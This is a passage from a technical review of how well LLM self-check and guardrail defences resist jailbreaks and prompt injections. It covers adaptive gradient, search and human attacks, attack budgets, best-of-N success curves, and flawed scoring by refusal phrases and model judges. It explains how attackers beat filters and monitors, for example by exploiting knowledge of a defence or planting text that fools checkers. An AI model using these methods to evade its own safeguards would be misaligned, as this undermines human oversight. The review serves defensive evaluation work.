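Some of this improvement may come from the scoring. For four of the five attacks, a reply counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that includes the single words "illegal" and "unethical". A model that has just been told to think about law and ethics is more likely to use those words, whether or not it then helps. For the fifth attack, a set of jailbreaks collected online, GPT-3.5 judged the replies and agreed closely with human raters. That attack's success rate fell from 48.4% to 3.4%, so the improvement isn't only an effect of the word list.

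The defence may not depend on the model's understanding of intentions. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues replaced every stated intention with random tokens, the online jailbreaks still succeeded less than 10% of the time. They attribute this to the format of the exchange. The second instruction, which tells the model to keep to its rules, may also explain much of the effect. An adaptive attack that only tries to corrupt the stated intention would therefore target a part the defence doesn't need.

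The main experiments include no attack designed around the two-stage procedure. The GCG suffix, for example, was optimised on undefended Vicuna models. Wu and colleagues suggested that a long request with mostly harmless aims could hide a harmful one from the summary. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival method, compared the two on Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It found prompted intention analysis weak against complex jailbreaks such as AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, another template-mutating attack. In the one failure it prints, the request included text telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. That example uses a version of the defence that does both stages in one pass, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues had already found much weaker on one of three models (39.0% against 6.1% for two stages).

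### Revising, and dividing the work between agents

A pipeline can also try to repair an answer, though there is less evidence on how well this works. Panda et al.'s attack success rate of zero for Llama 2 improving its own replies came from a single kind of attack, GCG. Zhang, Ding and colleagues compared a prompted method called Moral Self-Correction with a yes-or-no self-check on Vicuna-7B. Moral Self-Correction cut GCG's success rate from 83% to 26% and that of a set of semi-automatic jailbreaks from 70% to 49%. The self-check did about as well, with 24% and 53%, and took about twice as long as an undefended model, compared with three times as long for Moral Self-Correction.

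*AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between four agents, which can all be the same language model with different prompts. An orchestrator classifies a request as safe or unsafe. If it is classified as safe, a responder answers it, and an evaluator checks the request and answer together. If the evaluator flags a problem, the request returns to the orchestrator with the evaluator's objection, and the orchestrator can then send it to a deflector, which refuses. In the paper's example, the orchestrator classifies a question about how to visualise a cyberattack as safe, and the evaluator flags a problem only after the answer lists the stages of an attack in detail.

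The team used an automated tool to rewrite each agent's prompt until it did better on labelled examples. They report a 51% improvement over the undefended model on StrongREJECT, a fixed jailbreak benchmark. They also report that the system refused 7.9% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 18% to 55% for similar methods. The paper calls the system adaptive because it tunes itself, but a score on a fixed benchmark doesn't measure how it would do against an adaptive attack.

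Published attacks offer little guidance either. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that most attacks on agents target their reasoning and choice of actions, and that the stage where an agent reflects on its own work is the least attacked. Successful attacks on that stage may be scarce only because few people have tried.

### Does thinking longer help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, so a developer can get more checking by letting them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models more room to reason, but no training against the attacks and no attack-specific instructions. Across a variety of attacks, the attacker succeeded less often as the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate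 tended to zero. They also tried new attacks aimed at the reasoning and found settings in which more reasoning didn't help.

The benefit of more reasoning may depend on attackers being unable to access the intermediate steps. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) reproduced the benefit on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, by forcing them to reason for a set length. When they then assumed that attackers could access those steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

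Suppose, for example, that each step of exposed reasoning has an independent 1% chance of containing something harmful. The chance that at least one step does is then 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. The attacker may already have what they wanted from the reasoning, even if the final answer is a perfect refusal. Hiding the steps helps, but Wu and Xiang point to attacks that extract hidden reasoning, and to models that expose part of the process by calling outside tools while they reason.

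*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that results differ between models because extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. The model can then still follow its safety instructions. Models trained to resist attacks would therefore gain the most. In the paper's experiments with white-box attacks on images, extra reasoning began to help models that were less robust once the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes. If the hypothesis is right, longer reasoning would do little to strengthen a weak checker.

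It also makes every request slower and more expensive. Backtranslation roughly doubled the average time for ordinary questions, from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' machine, though stopping the second answer after 20 tokens reduced this to 50 seconds. A fair comparison would give each defence the same amount of computation, since a larger checker that answers in one word might work better for the same amount.

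### Testing a check that writes text

A checker that writes a critique can approve a reply in many different wordings, so GCG has no single target word, and the wording affects the steps that follow. The SelfDefend test shows the risk of using one fixed sentence as the target. Testers who give up on gradients may also miss attacks, because a chain of written steps can make a successful attack hard to find, much as broken gradients do in image defences. The attack may still exist, as PAIR showed with backtranslation. A tester can start with a search that needs only the pipeline's final output, then use gradients to attack a simplified version and try the resulting attacks on the real pipeline.

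Randomness raises a different problem, because the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. Both SelfDefend's GPT experiments and the intention-analysis tests set this randomness to zero, which makes results repeatable but may not match a deployed product. With randomness on, a tester has to run each attack many times and estimate its chance of success, p. An attacker who can send it k times succeeds at least once with probability

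1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

if the runs are independent.

The average failure rate across a test set isn't enough to work out how often an attacker who retries will succeed. Suppose 2% of all runs produce harmful output. If every request has a 2% chance of doing so, an attacker who tries each one 60 times will succeed on about 70% of them. If the pipeline always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest, the attacker will succeed on only 2%, however many times they try. Testers therefore need to report the rate for each request. The attack search is also random. In the backtranslation tests, PAIR succeeded slightly more often against the response check than against the bare generator (94% and 92%), even though the check could only block replies. The difference is one request out of 50, and it must come from variation between runs.

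When each reviewer in a multi-round defence reads what the last one wrote, an early mistake can carry through to later rounds. If three reviewers each miss 10% of harmful replies, the combined miss rate could be as high as 10%, rather than the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. The test therefore has to run the whole loop, with the same limit on rounds as the real product and the same rule for what happens when the limit is reached. It should also count harmful text in any draft or critique that the user can see, since it does damage there too.

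Finally, revision can leave an answer partly harmful. A rewritten reply might open with a warning but keep half the instructions. A search for refusal phrases could count that reply as safe. The scoring in the backtranslation tests could do the same, because GPT-4 rated harm from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Under that scoring, a defence that lowered every 10 to an 8 would be recorded as stopping every attack.

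In the table below, "none found" means only that the defence's strength against an informed attacker is unknown. The percentages are attack success rates.

| Defence | Static result | Adaptive test | Adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend, direct checker | GPT-3.5: PAIR 7%, DrAttack 62%; Llama 2: GCG 4% | Yes with black-box search, partial with gradients | GPT-3.5: PAIR 22%; Llama 2: GCG 32% |
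| SelfDefend, intent checker | GPT-3.5: PAIR 12%, DrAttack 16%; Llama 2: GCG 9% | Yes with black-box search, partial with gradients | GPT-3.5: PAIR 25%; Llama 2: GCG 4%, from a doubtful target |
| Backtranslation | Vicuna-13B: PAIR 6% | Yes with black-box search, no with gradients | Vicuna-13B: PAIR 44% |
| Intention analysis | Vicuna-7B: average 2.9% over five attacks | None found | Unknown |
| Moral Self-Correction | Vicuna-7B: GCG 26% | None found | Unknown |
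| AegisLLM | 51% improvement on StrongREJECT | None found | Unknown |
| Longer reasoning | o1 models: success often tends to zero | Partial | Open models: less robust when attackers can reach the reasoning |

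## How much the attacker knows and how hard it searches

Brown and colleagues' attacker could compute gradients through both models, while the attacker in the backtranslation tests saw only text. When a defence withstands one attacker and fails against another, the reason could be what the attacker knew, what they saw after each try, or how long they kept trying.

The broadest evidence on this comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. None of these defences had a language model judge its own reply for harm, so the results apply to self-check defences only by analogy.

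### Twelve defences and one loop

The defences fall into four families:

- Prompting defences add text around the request. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimised against known attacks.
- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model itself on examples of attacks.
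- Filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate detectors that block whatever they flag.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden test whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

Nasr and colleagues ran four versions of the same attack loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores how close each one came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and updates the method that produces the next batch. The gradient version was GCG, which they used only on RPO because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker was a language model whose weights they adjusted to make high-scoring inputs more likely. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier candidates, eight at a time, drawing on a stored pool of good and varied ones. The fourth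 version was a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated versions still needed people to design the scoring for each defence.

On HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They also beat StruQ in every case tested. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with search. The Data Sentinel result is measured as task accuracy instead. The attack switched the model from the user's classification task to the attacker's, which the model then did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

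The team tested the other seven defences against prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email and calendars. The next table gives attack success rates on 80 AgentDojo cases for two of the models tested. "Tries" is the median number of attempts the search needed when it succeeded, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

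| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Tries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tries | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |
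| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |

The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, while the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a defence. A static test alone would therefore suggest that this model needed no protection.

The main claim, that attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, depends partly on the model being defended. It holds for Gemini but not for GPT-5 Mini, which resisted more of the attacks even without a defence. On Gemini, PIGuard hindered the search most, cutting the search's success rate from 100% to 71%. But the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

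### How much of this applies to a self-check

A filter does much the same job as a checker that reads the request. Nasr and colleagues found that three filters let through at least 90% of the attacks on Gemini. The loop that beat them requires only a score that improves as the attack gets closer to succeeding, so it doesn't depend on how a filter works inside. A self-check also gives the attacker something to score, even if it is only whether the model refuses or answers.

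The 90% figure may not transfer directly, for two reasons. First, three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on known attacks, and a large chat model may interpret text much better. Second, the task differs. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the instructions in a prompt injection can be legitimate in themselves. Sending an email, for example, is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it. A harmful reply to a jailbreak contains the harmful content itself, so a checker that reads the reply has more evidence.

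The same paper tested something closer to a self-check, using GPT-4o to judge whether the data read by a GPT-4o agent contained an injection. This cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 1.3%, but only against four fixed attacks. The detector missed at least a fifth of the injected texts, but the success rate stayed low because most of those injections would have failed anyway.

Direct tests on self-checks are still the better guide to actual attack success rates, such as the 67% that Brown and colleagues reached against Vicuna. The attacks on the 12 defences add breadth because they succeeded without gradients and on much stronger models than Vicuna.

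### What secrecy was worth to MELON

Of the 12 defences, MELON is the most similar to a self-check, because it runs the agent's own model a second time. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a successful injection makes the agent's next action depend on the planted text instead of the user's request. The second run therefore replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising the data and following any instructions in it. If a tool call in the original run closely resembles one from the second run, the user's request evidently didn't cause it, and MELON stops the agent.

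In Zhu and colleagues' own tests of MELON, the four fixed attacks succeeded on average 0.24% of the time with GPT-4o and 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. MELON's second run roughly doubles the cost of using the model. MELON also stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks, though Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real risks because the user had asked the agent to follow unchecked instructions from outside.

Nasr and colleagues tested their search on Llama 3.3 70B. It succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model wasn't told about the defence, and 95% when it had full knowledge of the defence's paper and code. The informed search soon found inputs that had different effects in the defence's two runs.

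Knowing the defence raised the attacker's success rate less than searching did, but it removed most of the protection that remained. In the same study, a fixed attack got past MELON 23% of the time. Searching without knowledge of the defence raised this by 53 points to 76%, and knowledge added another 19 points, bringing it to 95%. The search succeeded every time against undefended Llama, so the remaining failures were due to MELON. These fell from 24% of cases to 5% when the attacker knew the defence, which means that about four-fifths of the protection MELON gave against the search depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

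These figures need some caution. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs of their search, and the 19-point difference amounts to about 15 of the 80 cases. The 23% for a fixed attack is also far above anything Zhu and colleagues measured on the same model, perhaps because the cases or the set-up differed.

The attacker may also have had more access than MELON's threat model allows. Zhu and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the agent's inputs or outputs, but the search used those outputs as feedback. Under the 2019 guide's rule, an attack outside the stated threat model doesn't count as a break. However, the threat model still allows an attacker to download Llama, rebuild MELON from the paper and search on the copy. This test doesn't measure how often attacks found that way would work on someone else's agent.

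The word "provable" in MELON's full title refers to an extension with n different neutral requests, which flags an attack when the average similarity exceeds a threshold θ. If μ is the expected similarity for attacked runs and the n results are independent, then

probability of a miss ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.0003. But μ depends on the attack, and an informed attacker will look for inputs that lower it. Once μ falls below θ, the bound no longer applies, and adding more neutral requests makes a miss more likely.

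MELON is also an example of why rewording a leaked checking prompt may not help. Zhu and colleagues tried five versions of the neutral request, and the success rate of a fixed attack stayed between 0.95% and 1.43% with all five. Rewording would also do little against the informed attack, because that attack exploited the difference between the user's task and the substitute task. An attacker who knows that a self-check exists can also guess most of its prompt, because any version has to ask whether the text is harmful.

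An attacker who doesn't know there is a defence may still defeat it. Nasr and colleagues didn't tell their human contestants that some agents had defences, and the contestants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON. A developer who wants to count a prompt's secrecy as protection should measure attack success both for attackers who know the prompt and for attackers who don't, and rely only on the figure for those who know it if the prompt could leak.

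### Knowledge, access, feedback and budget

The MELON comparison is useful because it changed one of the attacker's advantages and kept the rest roughly fixed. A threat model needs to specify the attacker's knowledge of the design, access to weights or scores, budget, and feedback after each try. An attacker who knows a defence's source code may still get no feedback. Even within the one study, the attackers differed on several of these points.

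| Attacker | Knowledge of the defence | Feedback after each try | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The methods section of the defence's paper | The output and a score, partly based on the model's probabilities | 32 sessions of five tries per case |
| Search | For MELON, tested with none and with full knowledge | The output, a written critique and a mark from 1 to 10; for filters, also their confidence score | Up to 800 tries per case |
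| People | Not told about any defence | The agent's reasoning and tool calls, then whether the attack had worked | Up to each participant |

Feedback matters because the loop has to score each attack. Nasr and colleagues explain that their search would become random guessing if it received only success or failure, since a near miss would score the same as a hopeless attempt. They therefore used a second model to rate how close the attack had come, based on the agent's output.

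A self-check pipeline can limit this feedback by returning the same fixed refusal whether the generator declined or the checker blocked the reply. The attacker then can't tell which model stopped the attack. SelfDefend's refusals reveal much more because they quote the offending part of the request. A fixed refusal is less useful when both models are public, because the attacker can run a copy of the pipeline and read every intermediate step.

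It is hard to measure how much feedback helps an attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read earlier responses and change its approach, while the agents kept no memory between rounds. Attack success was between 0% and 1% when only the first round counted, and rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

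Repetition alone could explain much of the large apparent benefit from adapting, because the attacker had 15 tries instead of one. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success and the attacker learned nothing, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 14% of the time. With a 0.5% chance per try, that figure would be 7%. Isolating the effect of feedback would require a comparison with 15 fresh first attempts by an attacker who couldn't see the responses.

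### Should the budget have a limit?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that some security depends on attackers having limited computing power, as in cryptography, where breaking a cipher would take more computing than anyone has. But they don't think a defence is secure in that sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

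A company running a chatbot could reasonably object that its attackers do have limits. They pay for queries, the service restricts how fast they can send them, and failed attempts may get their accounts closed. About half of the search's successes against MELON on Gemini took more than 20 tries, so a strict limit of 20 would have prevented those. Testers reported spending 100 hours on one jailbreak of Anthropic's newer classifier system, which would put off many people.

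These limits have to work in practice, though. Suppose a service closes any account after five flagged requests, and its checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. An innocent user will lose their account after 500 requests on average. An attacker can open more accounts, or search on a copy of the pipeline and send only the finished attack, and one who plants text in a web page doesn't need an account.

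Each position is defensible for a different claim. A paper that calls a defence robust should assume a very large attack budget. A company that claims only to make attacks difficult can assume a limited one, provided it states the limit and can enforce it.

A budget can also be too small to support any claim. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested its defence against increasingly well-informed attackers, but gave them a budget of only 10. In the AgentDojo search by Nasr and colleagues, the lowest median number of tries to a successful attack, across all models and defences, was 13. A limit of 10 would therefore have missed at least half of the successes against even the easiest targets.

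The small budget matters less for that paper's main claim, that no attacker could authorise an action, because the claim also rests on exhaustive enumeration and on a design that keeps authority away from untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data, because most of their attacks were bound to fail against them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether defences that control an agent's actions can withstand a strong, optimised attack. A self-check can't easily use the same approach of controlling actions, because the harm in a jailbreak is in the text itself, and something has to judge that text.

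### Success against the number of tries

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A defence that seems to stop nearly every attack would then fail against most attackers who keep trying for an afternoon.

Real attempts are seldom independent in this way. An attacker who reads the responses gets better with practice, and one whose account is closed has to stop. Requests also differ in difficulty, so a failed attempt suggests that the request may be hard.

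Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). For a large number of tries N, the share of requests on which the attacker has succeeded at least once is then approximately

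ASR(N) ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero, so success grows slowly. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

In an invented example with α = 0.2 and β = 9.8, the average chance of success per try is the same 2%, but the attacker succeeds on only about 39% of requests after 100 tries at each. If every request had an equal 2% chance, the figure would be 87%. After 1,000 tries, the attacker succeeds on 61% of requests, compared with practically 100% if the chances were equal.

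Applying the average success rate to every request makes the attacker look too strong, but Feng and colleagues show that estimating a separate rate for each request makes the attacker look too weak. They made 100 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests and used the separate rates to predict the result after 1,000 attempts. For one attack on GPT-4.1 mini, this predicted 77%, but the true figure was 93%. This method gives a zero chance of success to any request that had no successes in 100 attempts, when many of these requests only needed more attempts. Predictions based on the beta distribution gave 89%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and scorer, these predictions reduced the average error from 12 percentage points to 1.7.

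The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better on a single attempt than an attack that made random changes to the letters of the request. By 15 attempts the random attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. The ranking of two defences could change in the same way, so a tester should plot attack success against the number of attempts instead of reporting it for only one number of attempts.

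Extending such a curve beyond the tested range is riskier. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fitted power laws to 1,000 samples and forecast success for up to ten times as many, with an average error of 4.6%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, and attributes a later change in its shape to limited dataset size. Feng and colleagues also tested models without a separate checker. If a self-check blocks some requests every time, a forecast for the whole pipeline could be too high, because a beta distribution cannot represent a group of requests with exactly zero chance of success.

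All of these curves count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it as broken only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time would succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The success rate for one attempt is the relevant figure for an attacker who gets a single chance.

### People against automated search

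Nasr and colleagues found that human contestants were better than their automated search at attacking language models, whereas in image research a program could find adversarial examples far better than any person. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario.

The comparison favours the people because it is between the best result from a large crowd and a single run of the search. Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with individuals. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, or about 22, while the search succeeded in 20 and did better than the other two. Nasr and colleagues expect the search to do considerably better with several independent runs.

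The defences look much better when measured by the share of contest submissions that succeeded. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, MELON reduced that share from 11.1% to 0.4%. The 0.4% and the 69 successes are both accurate, but the share depends heavily on who took part. A contest attracts many beginners and people who send the same thing repeatedly, so the share is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

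In a larger contest, attacks also rarely succeeded, but every model failed at least once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Only 8,648 succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Some combinations of model and scenario had no successes, so even the 0.5% rate is an average over very unequal cases.

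Most of these attacks had to do two things at once, like an attack on a generator and its checker. The agent had to carry out the harmful action and then write a final reply that gave no hint of it. A checker that read only that reply would have had little evidence of the harmful action.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But participants had limited time and varied in skill. A better attacker with the same information could do more, so the results can't be an upper bound on the worst case.

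Skill may explain part of the crowd's advantage, since a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results in that contest. Variety probably explains some of it too. Jain and colleagues pooled the attacks from three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best single model produced. A tester who can't recruit hundreds of people could recover some of that variety by using several attacking models and restarting each search from scratch.

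## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attack success rate depends on the scorer, meaning the person, rule or model that decides for the evaluation whether a reply is harmful. Most researchers use a list of refusal phrases, a language model judge, or human reviewers. These scorers can give different rates for the same replies.

### Refusal phrases

The scorer that needs the least compute checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if none appears. Brown and colleagues took this rule from the original GCG work.

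The rule can count useless rambling as a success, and it can also count a reply as a failure when the reply apologises and then gives full instructions. Brown and colleagues print one successful attack in which the reply warns that hacking is illegal, then offers two general steps about looking for weaknesses and planning how to use them. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that reply is harmful.

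Phrase lists also distort comparisons between checkers. Suppose an attack produces 95 replies without a refusal phrase, and 20 of them are useless. A perfect checker that reads replies would block the 75 harmful ones and pass the other 20, so its attack success rate (ASR) under the phrase list would be at least 20%. A cruder checker that reads requests and blocks all 95 would have an ASR of 0%. In Brown and colleagues' generator-only test, checkers that read the request did slightly better than those that read the reply. Some of that gap may come from useless replies that the reply checkers were right to pass, but human labels would be needed to confirm this.

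### Model judges

A model judge rates the harm of a reply in light of the request, so it can recognise a useless answer. Whether an attack counts as successful then depends on the cut-off. *SoK* had GPT-4o rate replies from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well such judges work, used human raters and a similar scale but counted any score of 3 or more as harmful. A reply that mostly complied but added some reservations could count as a failed attack in the first study and a successful one in the second.

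The result also depends on what the judge counts. *SoK* reports both how many attacks got past each guardrail and how many produced a harmful reply. Averaged over nine attacks on Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard let through 70% of the jailbreaks when it read only the request. But it lowered the ASR only from 23.7% to 22.7%, because most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

A judge's mistakes can move the ASR in either direction. Let A be the true ASR, t the share of harmful outputs that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless outputs that it calls harmful. Then

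measured ASR = t · A + f · (1 − A)

If a judge flags 70% of successful attacks (t = 70%) and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones (f = 5%), it will measure a true attack success rate (ASR) of 30% as 24.5%. If a defence then cuts the true rate to 2%, the measured rate will be 6.3%, more than three times the true rate. The defence has removed 93% of the successful attacks, but the measured reduction is 74%.

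A tester who knows t and f can solve for the true rate:

A = (measured ASR − f) / (t − f)

The tester has to estimate both from human labels on outputs of the same pipeline under the same attack. Figures from an undefended model are unsuitable because t is likely to fall once the checker removes the harmful replies that are easy to recognise and leaves the difficult ones.

### When the checker marks its own work

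Self-check defences have an extreme version of this problem. Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests, the generator replies to each, and the checker reads every reply. Human reviewers, who don't see the checker's verdicts, then label all 100 replies and find that 60 are harmful.

| | Harmful, by human label | Harmless, by human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocks | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| Checker passes | 15 | 36 | 51 |

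The true ASR is 15%, because 15 harmful replies reach the user. If the scorer is the same model as the checker, given the same question and run without randomness, it repeats the checker's verdicts. The checker labelled all 51 released replies harmless, so the scorer labels them harmless too, and the measured ASR is zero.

The same scorer would put the undefended ASR at 49%, the share of replies it flags. A paper using it would report a fall from 49% to 0%, when the real fall was from 60% to 15%. Better attacks could never expose the mistake, because the measured ASR would still be zero even if an attacker found inputs that got all 60 harmful replies past the checker.

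Checking for refusal phrases gives a third result. Suppose none of the 15 harmful replies that got through contains a phrase on the list, and neither do 16 of the 36 harmless ones. All 31 would count as successful attacks, so the success rate for the same 100 replies would be 31%, compared with 0% and 15% under the other two methods.

Rewording the scorer's question or using a related model makes the circularity less obvious but doesn't necessarily remove it. A scorer might recognise 90% of harmful replies in general but only three of the 15 that the checker missed, and it would then report a success rate of 3% instead of 15%. This could realistically happen, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one of the four judges agreed with the human label on only 17% of the replies that the other three had misclassified, though it did about as well as guessing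 across all replies. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, so a majority vote among several models can't replace human labels.

*SoK* avoids the direct form of the problem by using GPT-4o as a separate judge, but that judge may not be fully independent of every guardrail. For example, SelfDefend's small checkers were trained on GPT-4's answers and may share some of its errors. The overlap is probably limited because the checkers assess requests, while the judge rates replies.

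### Attacks that exploit the scorer

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives the most detailed evidence on how judges perform on replies produced by attacks. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and using four attacks: GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's ratings, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered copies of a request. A judge trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark flagged replies as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of those.

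Human labellers rated only 1,437 of those replies harmful, or about 22%, so nearly four in five of the apparent successes were false. (The paper prints 78% next to that count, but 22% fits its report that labels become rarer as the harm rating rises.) The share of false successes shouldn't be read as the judge's general error rate, because the sample contains different numbers of replies for each attack and request.

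The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to one passage and 53% according to another. Changing the score at which a reply counted as harmful wouldn't have helped much. For one judge, JailJudge, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful reply scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, this ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack, where 50% is chance.

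The coin flip in the paper's title refers to judges' accuracy on a difficult subset of replies. Their accuracy over all replies would be much higher, because most failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which almost any judge can recognise. But the difficult replies are the ones that matter for a reported attack success rate, because each would have counted as a success.

Nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had called safe, so the number of harmful replies it missed is unknown. The paper corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. This correction can only lower the rate. If a judge flags 40% of replies with a precision of 50%, the corrected rate is 20%. But if 5% of the unflagged replies are also harmful, the true rate is 23%.

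False alarms build up when an attacker makes many attempts. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this study. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. An evaluation that stops at the first flagged reply would then record a successful attack. In one case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. False alarms could make any curve of success against the number of attempts rise, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

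The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. At a precision of 22%, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful, and five have a 71% chance of including at least one harmful reply if the judge's errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that misreads one reply to a request may misread the next in the same way. Reading all five replies would show whether any of them is harmful.

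Attackers can also exploit a judge without meaning to. In Nasr and colleagues' tests of StruQ, the attacker had to make the target model print a set phrase. The attacking model started repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This raised the score but gave no information about the defence. For two other defences, their attack scores included the verdict of the HarmBench classifier, one of the judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They warn that automated raters can be unreliable, and they checked all their attacks by hand.

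Checking the successes by hand removes false ones but doesn't recover real ones that the automatic score rejected. In the human contest, software scored each attempt by checking what the agent had done, and human judges ruled on appeals, which allowed them to recover successes the software had missed. Contestants have little reason to appeal a success they were wrongly awarded, so appeals and manual checks complement each other.

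Missed successes are a particular risk in tests of self-checks. An attacker may plant text in a reply to make the checker call it safe. If a model judge then reads the same reply, the planted text may fool the judge too, and the successful attack will be counted as a failure, lowering the measured ASR. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier tests in which optimised attacks made judges classify every harmful output as safe. It didn't test defended pipelines itself, so its error rates can't be applied to them.

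### What human reviewers can settle

Human labels are the best available standard, but reviewers also need a definition of harm. The reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model had tried to comply, even if the result would have been useless, so malicious code that didn't run could count as harmful. This is a sensible way to measure whether safety training failed, but it is a weaker measure of how much an attacker gained, which may take an expert to judge.

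Reviewers make mistakes too. The researchers checked 90 of the labels they had bought from an outside company and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. An error rate of a few percent matters little when half the replies are harmful, but it can greatly inflate a very low ASR. If 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful and reviewers mislabel 2% of the harmless ones, they will add about 20 false successes to the 10 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent success without knowing which defence produced it or what the first reviewer decided.

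Labelling everything is often too expensive, so a tester can have people label all the apparent successes and a random sample of the rest. The sample gives an estimate of the missed harm that *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out.

### Harmless requests are half of the result

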